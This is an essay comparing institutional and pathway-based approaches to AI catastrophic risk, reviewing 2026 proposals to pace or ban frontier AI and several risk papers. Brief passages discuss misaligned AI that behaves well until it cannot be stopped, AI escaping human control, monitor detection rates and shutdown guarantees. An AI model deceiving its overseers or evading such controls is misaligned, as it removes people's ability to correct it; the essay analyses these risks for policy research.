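After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records, a power due to expire in 2005. It renewed the power several times, while the NSA secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden leaked this in 2013. A federal privacy board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power was again about to expire. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but they achieved little until the public knew about the collection.

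Barak wants evidence both that a risk is real and that a safeguard works. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and compares them to violent revolutions, which often end in dictatorship. An essay in New Humanist argues that AI laws made out of fear should be debated in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It finds that the European Union's AI Act meets most of these tests but requires only periodic reviews and has no expiry date.

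### Who would control the brakes?

In 2026, governments already had some power to stop an AI model. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its abilities, according to Fortune (2026). These decisions were fast, but American law exempts export controls from much of the usual court review. New legislation could therefore restrain the government as well as the companies.

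Five proposals from 2026 would distribute this power differently.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

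In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws after safety advocates objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

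Amodei then proposed a stricter framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and give evaluators the same access as employees. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

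The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process. The "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham proposed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is the least detailed proposal. Countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

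| Proposal | Who gains power | Who checks that power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet; later, whoever operates the tools | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal officials, within narrow limits | A judge | Presumably once the risk has passed |
| Amodei's plan | A regulator, and government or licensed testers | Congress, which would set the thresholds | Each wait ends on a set day unless the regulator extends it |
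| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department under the president | Congress and the courts; an expert board only advises | The pause ends when the department is ready; the ban lasts until Congress repeals it |
| Manchester Compact | National governments, if they turn it into law | Their own parliaments and courts | A country can leave whenever it likes, unless the compact becomes binding |

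The letter's request is modest, but a tool for slowing AI worldwide would be useful to anyone who wanted to hold rivals back. Governments should decide who may use such a tool before it exists.

Anthropic's draft bill had the firmest check on officials. It would also have been the hardest to use against a misaligned AI, because the government would have had to prove that a disaster was imminent when the best evidence might be a few odd test results. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend development on similar grounds. In urgent cases, American judges can already issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. A similar compromise could let an AI regulator act first but require it to justify itself soon afterwards.

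Amodei's November plan corrects two weaknesses of the draft. Government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. These provisions restrain companies but hardly cover officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the people who could switch it off.

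Le Pogam has a point, though he has a business interest in lighter rules. A president who controlled the regulator could approve a friend's model and block a rival's. The regulator might even reject AI that refused unlawful orders, on the grounds that such AI was hard to control. Commissioners with fixed terms, published reasons and quick appeals would make such abuses harder.

The waiting period intrudes least on ordinary people. Suppose a company needs four months to build a much stronger model using the last one, so it gets through three generations a year. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the cycle would take seven months, or about 1.7 generations a year. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's own trial would allow about 2.7. Older models could still be used in the meantime, so the real slowdown would be smaller. Casar replied that slowing down was not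 enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Casar's bill would create much broader powers. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department could order companies to modify a system, take it offline or disable it, and reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A vague definition would let officials decide which companies were criminal, and the president can normally dismiss a cabinet secretary whose decisions he dislikes. The pause has a clearer boundary, since it would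 apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But it has no fixed end, and a president who wanted to keep it in place could delay writing the rules indefinitely.

Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could veto it. The Manchester Compact gives officials few new powers to abuse, but because it is a set of principles, it would not stop a company or country determined to go ahead.

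### Would a pause protect freedom?

Dickens thinks stopping the development of superintelligence is the best way to protect liberal democracy. If superintelligence would by default put everyone at the mercy of whoever controlled it, even strict controls on AI companies would take away far less freedom than letting them build it. Dickens's plan for spreading AI gradually would need much the same enforcement powers as a pause. Dickens also wishes the public could vote on whether companies may build unsafe, self-improving AI.

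Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Barak's distrust of centralised solutions suggests another objection. An agency that could find and stop every dangerous project would know a great deal about what people did with computers, and to enforce a ban worldwide it would also need a way to overrule governments.

For now, enforcement could resemble nuclear inspection, in which international inspectors check uranium plants and reactors without monitoring people's homes. A pause that covered only the largest data centres would not intrude on most people's lives. If it lasted many years while training methods improved, inspectors would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Governments could slow those improvements by restricting research, but that would also silence some of the people most likely to discover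 that an AI system was dangerous.

A pause would be especially dangerous if it bound companies but exempted the army or intelligence agencies, because only the government would then have access to the strongest AI. It would be safer if it also applied to government projects, covered only the largest training runs, and expired after a year or two unless the legislature voted to renew it. But companies would lobby against every renewal, and one lost vote could restart the race. A short pause of this kind still looks compatible with a free society, and Dickens's case for it is strong if superintelligence is close. The case for a permanent ban is weaker, because enforcing it would require more surveillance each time training methods improved.

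## How does this compare with studying AI risk pathway by pathway?

Most research on AI risk is about particular disasters. A researcher names a catastrophe, traces the steps that would lead to it, estimates how likely each step is, and looks for a place to break the chain. Take a terrorist group that wants to make a virus with the help of AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a group gets hold of a capable enough model, a 40% chance that it then gets past the model's safeguards, a 10% chance that it succeeds in making the virus, and a 50% chance that health services fail to contain the outbreak. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of the whole chain is

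0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%.

Halving any one of these numbers halves the total, so the researcher can look for the easiest one to halve. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A group that can get past the safeguards is probably more skilled than most, and if its chance of making the virus is 30% instead of 10%, the total is 3%.

Defenders of liberal institutions start by asking what social conditions would make many disasters less likely or easier to recover from, including disasters whose pathways nobody has traced.

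### From a failure to a permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, is a careful example of the pathway method. It examines how AI might lead to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. In its main example, a misaligned AI causes a disaster only if a series of barriers fails: testers miss the danger or managers ignore their warnings, the limits on what the system can reach don't hold, and the authorities neither prevent its use nor stop it in time. Even then, the loss is permanent only if the survivors can't preserve or rebuild enough.

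Each of these failures needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI could black out a continent would not be proof that people could never restore the power. The paper contains no estimates of the probabilities, but it does give a formula for combining them. The total risk is the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that the catastrophe leads to a permanent loss, plus the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe. With invented numbers, that might be

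10% × 20% + 1% = 3%.

The last 1% covers cases such as gradual disempowerment. An analyst who traced only sudden disasters would miss a third of the risk.

The formula also helps to avoid mistaking a lower recovery rate for a more fragile world. In the example, the 10% risk of catastrophe is made up of 8 percentage points of recoverable disasters and 2 of permanent ones, so people could recover from 80% of catastrophes. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the recoverable disasters to 2 points and the permanent ones to 1.5. The risk of a permanent loss from catastrophe would fall from 2% to 1.5%, even though people could now recover from only 57% of catastrophes.

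The paper covers concentrated power in three paragraphs of its 80 or so pages. It acknowledges that AI could give a few organisations great economic or political influence while working exactly as its operators intend. It also acknowledges that spreading AI widely creates other problems, because powerful systems may then be harder to monitor. But the paper holds that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow, so anyone who thinks it would has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why people can't correct it.

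That demand is reasonable, and researchers who study AI-enabled coups have tried to meet it. But if one company controlled most of the world's AI, a strict pathway analyst would record no established danger until someone had worked out the full pathway to harm, and by then the company might be too strong to restrain.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already grouped the dangers under four headings: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and AI that escapes human control. For each, it describes particular hazards, gives a story of how one might unfold, and suggests remedies.

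Some harms are hard to find by this method because no single step in them is dangerous. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of a government agency that invites public comment on a proposed rule. Officials treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. If everyone writes with AI, a letter's length and quality no longer show this, even if every letter comes from a real person and breaks no rule. A million such letters could leave the agency unable to tell what the public wants. Testing the AI would not reveal the problem, because helping to write each letter is what a good assistant should do.

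### Three invented risks

Suppose that over some period there is a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, a 4% chance from war and a 2% chance from an engineered pandemic, and that the three are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 11.6%.

A technical breakthrough that halved the risk from misaligned AI would bring the total down to

1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 8.7%.

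Now suppose better institutions would cut each of the three risks by a quarter, to 4.5%, 3% and 1.5%. The total would be almost exactly the same as with the breakthrough. So a modest reduction in every risk can be worth as much as a large reduction in the worst one. Which to pursue would depend on their costs and chances of success.

The comparison changes if institutions can do nothing about misaligned AI. That is a serious possibility, since an AI might behave well until nobody could stop it. Cutting only the other two risks by a quarter leaves

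1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.985 ≈ 10.2%,

which is about half the benefit. To match the breakthrough, institutions would have to halve the risks of both war and pandemic. They could also make one of the risks worse. If the freedom to publish raised the pandemic risk from 2% to 3%, while institutions still cut the other two by a quarter, the total would be 10.1%.

A shared cause favours the institutional approach. Suppose all three disasters can happen only during an all-out race between countries, which has a 20% chance of breaking out. During a race, the chances of the three are 30%, 20% and 10%, so that each is as likely overall as before. The total is

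0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 9.9%.

This is lower than 11.6% because the disasters now tend to coincide, and a case where humanity is lost to more than one of them counts only once. Halving the danger from misaligned AI during a race would bring the total to 7.8%. Reducing the chance of a race by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, would bring it to 7.4%, and halving that chance would bring it to 5%.

Two dictators could also agree not to race, so the example doesn't show that liberal institutions are the best way to prevent a race. The shared cause might not be political. If all three risks depended on a sudden scientific discovery, fair elections might do little to reduce any of them. The example supports looking for shared causes, but defenders of liberal institutions still have to show that these institutions address those causes.

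### A government automates its army

If a government replaced most of its soldiers with machines that obey the head of state, a pathway analyst would begin by naming a disaster, most obviously an accidental war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one system might mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate at once. The enemy's machines would strike back, and the exchange might be over before anyone understood how it had begun. They call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. A bombed city could not recover as quickly as the stock market did.

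The analyst could add other pathways from the same catalogue. Hackers or a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons. Leaders might go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers would die, and commanders might blame war crimes on the software. Each pathway suggests a remedy, such as checking one warning system against another or requiring a person to approve any retaliation.

A defender of liberal institutions would ask who could still refuse an order once AI replaces soldiers. Even if every sensor works, nobody hacks anything and no war breaks out, the head of state no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and no longer has to offer anything to the families whose children used to serve. By the time the last soldiers have been replaced, citizens have lost one of their main protections, even though nothing has happened that an analyst studying separate risk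 pathways would have listed.

Asking who can refuse would not uncover a faulty sensor, though. A country could put its machines under the joint command of the president, parliament and the courts and still start a war by accident because a sensor failed.

Both approaches recommend keeping a human in the chain of command, but each requires a different kind of person. Someone who has to recognise a false alarm needs good information, enough time and steady nerves, and a colonel loyal to the president could do that job well. Someone who has to stop a coup must be someone the president can't dismiss, and doesn't need to know about radar. A president who appointed the loyal colonel could truthfully say that a human approved every attack, even though the appointment had removed the main check on a coup.

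Requiring approval can also provide less protection than it seems to. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and whose crew did not know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer both had to agree before the submarine could launch its nuclear torpedo. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, both did, so the two-person rule would not have stopped the launch. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be on board, prevented it by persuading the captain to wait for orders.

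Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the danger to citizens in their chapter on malicious use, where they warn that AI could let a small group control a population without enlisting millions of willing officials. Their discussion of military AI is mostly about war between countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats military escalation and concentrated power under separate headings. A defence ministry that read only the military parts could fix every problem they describe and still build an army well suited to a coup.

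### Tests, surprises and speed

The pathway method is easier to test because researchers can study one step of a long pathway on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes replacing the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction with narrower ones, such as how often monitors detect a given dangerous behaviour in time to respond, and how often the response works. If monitors catch 90% of cases in time and operators stop 80% of those, 28% of all cases get through, and a company can measure whether a new safeguard lowers that figure. The results may not hold for much more capable systems, and researchers can learn little about rebuilding a civilisation from restoring one hospital's computers.

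The evidence about institutions comes mostly from history. Unlike laboratory tests, it covers decisions made by real rulers, but none of those rulers had machines that could replace their people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest simulating how institutions would cope with AI before the problems arrive. A simulation might show how many AI-written complaints a tax office could handle before its backlog became permanent. It would be less useful for predicting whether a general would obey an illegal order, because the designers would have to build in their own guess about how generals behave.

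The institutional approach ought to do better against unforeseen dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of malicious use cover only what they can foresee. With a free press, reporters can investigate dangers that no expert has thought of. But someone has to notice the danger in time to respond, so institutions protect well against surprises that unfold slowly but poorly against sudden ones.

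Technical researchers can prepare for surprises too. *AI Neorealism*, a short forum post, lists several ways that AI might cause a permanent catastrophe. In one, AI systems gradually acquire nearly all the means of production through transactions that are each innocent. The post then stops trying to list every possible failure and assumes something close to the worst case. One of its suggestions is to train AI with a guarantee that, with very high probability, it will shut down within a set time. Such a guarantee, if anyone could achieve it, would help against many failures that nobody had predicted, but not against a ruler who restarted the system.

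Double counting is a problem for both approaches. Adding the three invented risks gives 12%, which is close to the correct total if they are independent but well above the correct total of 9.9% if they all depend on a race. Expected losses are simpler because, according to the 2026 paper, analysts can add them even when the disasters are connected, provided that they account for the connections when estimating each loss and don't count the same death twice.

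Advocates of better institutions can similarly double-count benefits. A law that protects whistleblowers might prevent an accident with a misaligned AI and might also expose a coup. It would be fair to credit the law with both, but wrong to count them again as benefits of "stronger institutions."

Studying AI risk pathway by pathway usually gives clearer guidance on what to do than focusing on institutions does. An engineer who learns that two safety checks rely on the same data can replace one of them, but an official asked to strengthen democracy might not know where to begin. The best institutional proposals avoid this vagueness by specifying which office will act, what power it will have and when. For example, a law might require annual audits from 2028.

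The pathway method is also faster, at least at first. A company can add a safeguard within weeks, while a new law may take years and a tradition of independent courts may take generations. The length of task that AI can complete is doubling every few months, which is a strong reason to work on known pathways now. But protecting existing courts can be quick, and a country that loses them may take decades to rebuild them. A company also has to keep finding new safeguards as AI gains new abilities, whereas a good court can hear cases involving any of those abilities.

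*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that institutions might not adapt to AI well enough or soon enough without special effort. Some people think they will, as they did to aviation and nuclear power, but the paper argues that past success shows only that adaptation is possible. Even keeping pace with AI might not be enough. If today's safeguards cover only half of the dangerous things AI can do, and both grow at the same rate, half will always remain uncovered.

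### Attempts to combine the two

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity while pursuing some trivial goal. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which makes the accumulative kind easy to overlook.

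Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because so few people trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the cyberattacks.

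This is still a pathway whose steps an analyst could study, but the steps include the condition of institutions. The analyst could therefore assess how much institutions matter by running through the same blackout with and without a trusted government and comparing the results.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted the entire world economy. Covid shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

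Another objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is closer to how societies fail, and she calls for monitoring that would give a warning before a society reached a critical threshold. She does not specify where the thresholds lie. A government that didn't know them might see public trust fall from 40% to 35% and be unable to tell whether the drop was dangerous.

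She proposes two layers of government for the two kinds of risk. Separate bodies would watch for growing harms in their own sectors and share what they found, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI and respond to emergencies. The separate bodies would fit comfortably into a liberal state, but the central authority would need the same limits as any other AI regulator.

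Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, combine the methods differently. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They list about 400 research questions and organise most of them by four scenarios for how governments might respond to AI. They then rate each scenario on four dangers:

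| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, and eventually use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

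This table is close to the institutional approach, since each row describes a political condition and the columns show its effect on several risks. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Even their preferred scenario gets only a medium rating for lock-in, perhaps because an organisation that could stop AI everywhere would itself be very powerful.

The scenarios don't specify whether the governments in them are accountable. An American project overseen by independent courts and a hostile Congress would probably carry a lower risk of lock-in than one run by a president who ignored both. Splitting each row into versions with and without working liberal institutions would show where those institutions matter most. They might greatly affect the risk of lock-in but have almost no effect on the risk of loss of control.

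The two approaches also affect each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that making each model safe is useful only if working institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. They add that safety training can cause political harm. If most people consult similarly trained models, the range of opinions they express in public may narrow. A government department that adopts a model also adopts the developer's rules about what the model may say or do, even though voters never approved them.

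### What each side says against the other

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably followed by human extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. To someone who shares that view, work on courts and elections can look like a distraction from preventing that outcome, because rights protect no one if humanity is extinct. The claim that good institutions reduce risk is also so broad that almost any success could seem to confirm it.

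The best reply is that a solution to alignment is useless if companies are in too much of a hurry to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues catalogue many technical hazards, but they believe that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to end the AI races. They call for broad measures as well as targeted ones. Their view supports having some authority that can make companies slow down, but it doesn't show that the authority has to be democratic. Defenders of liberal institutions need separate evidence for that. They also need to say in advance what would prove them wrong, such as finding that countries with independent courts and a free press disclose AI accidents no faster than others.

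Pathway researchers are criticised in turn for tending to treat the government as the body that applies the safeguards, and so forgetting that it can be a source of danger. A government that restricts access to AI and watches for terrorists becomes more powerful with each pathway it closes. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger, warning that intense surveillance, combined with keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few, could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

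A pathway researcher can reply that tyranny is another catastrophe to trace. Research on AI-enabled coups does this by identifying what plotters would need and how they could be stopped, such as through audits and shared military command. This is a good answer for dangers that someone has already thought of. For other dangers, a country depends on people who are free to point them out, and a government that was becoming dangerous would have strong reason to silence those people.
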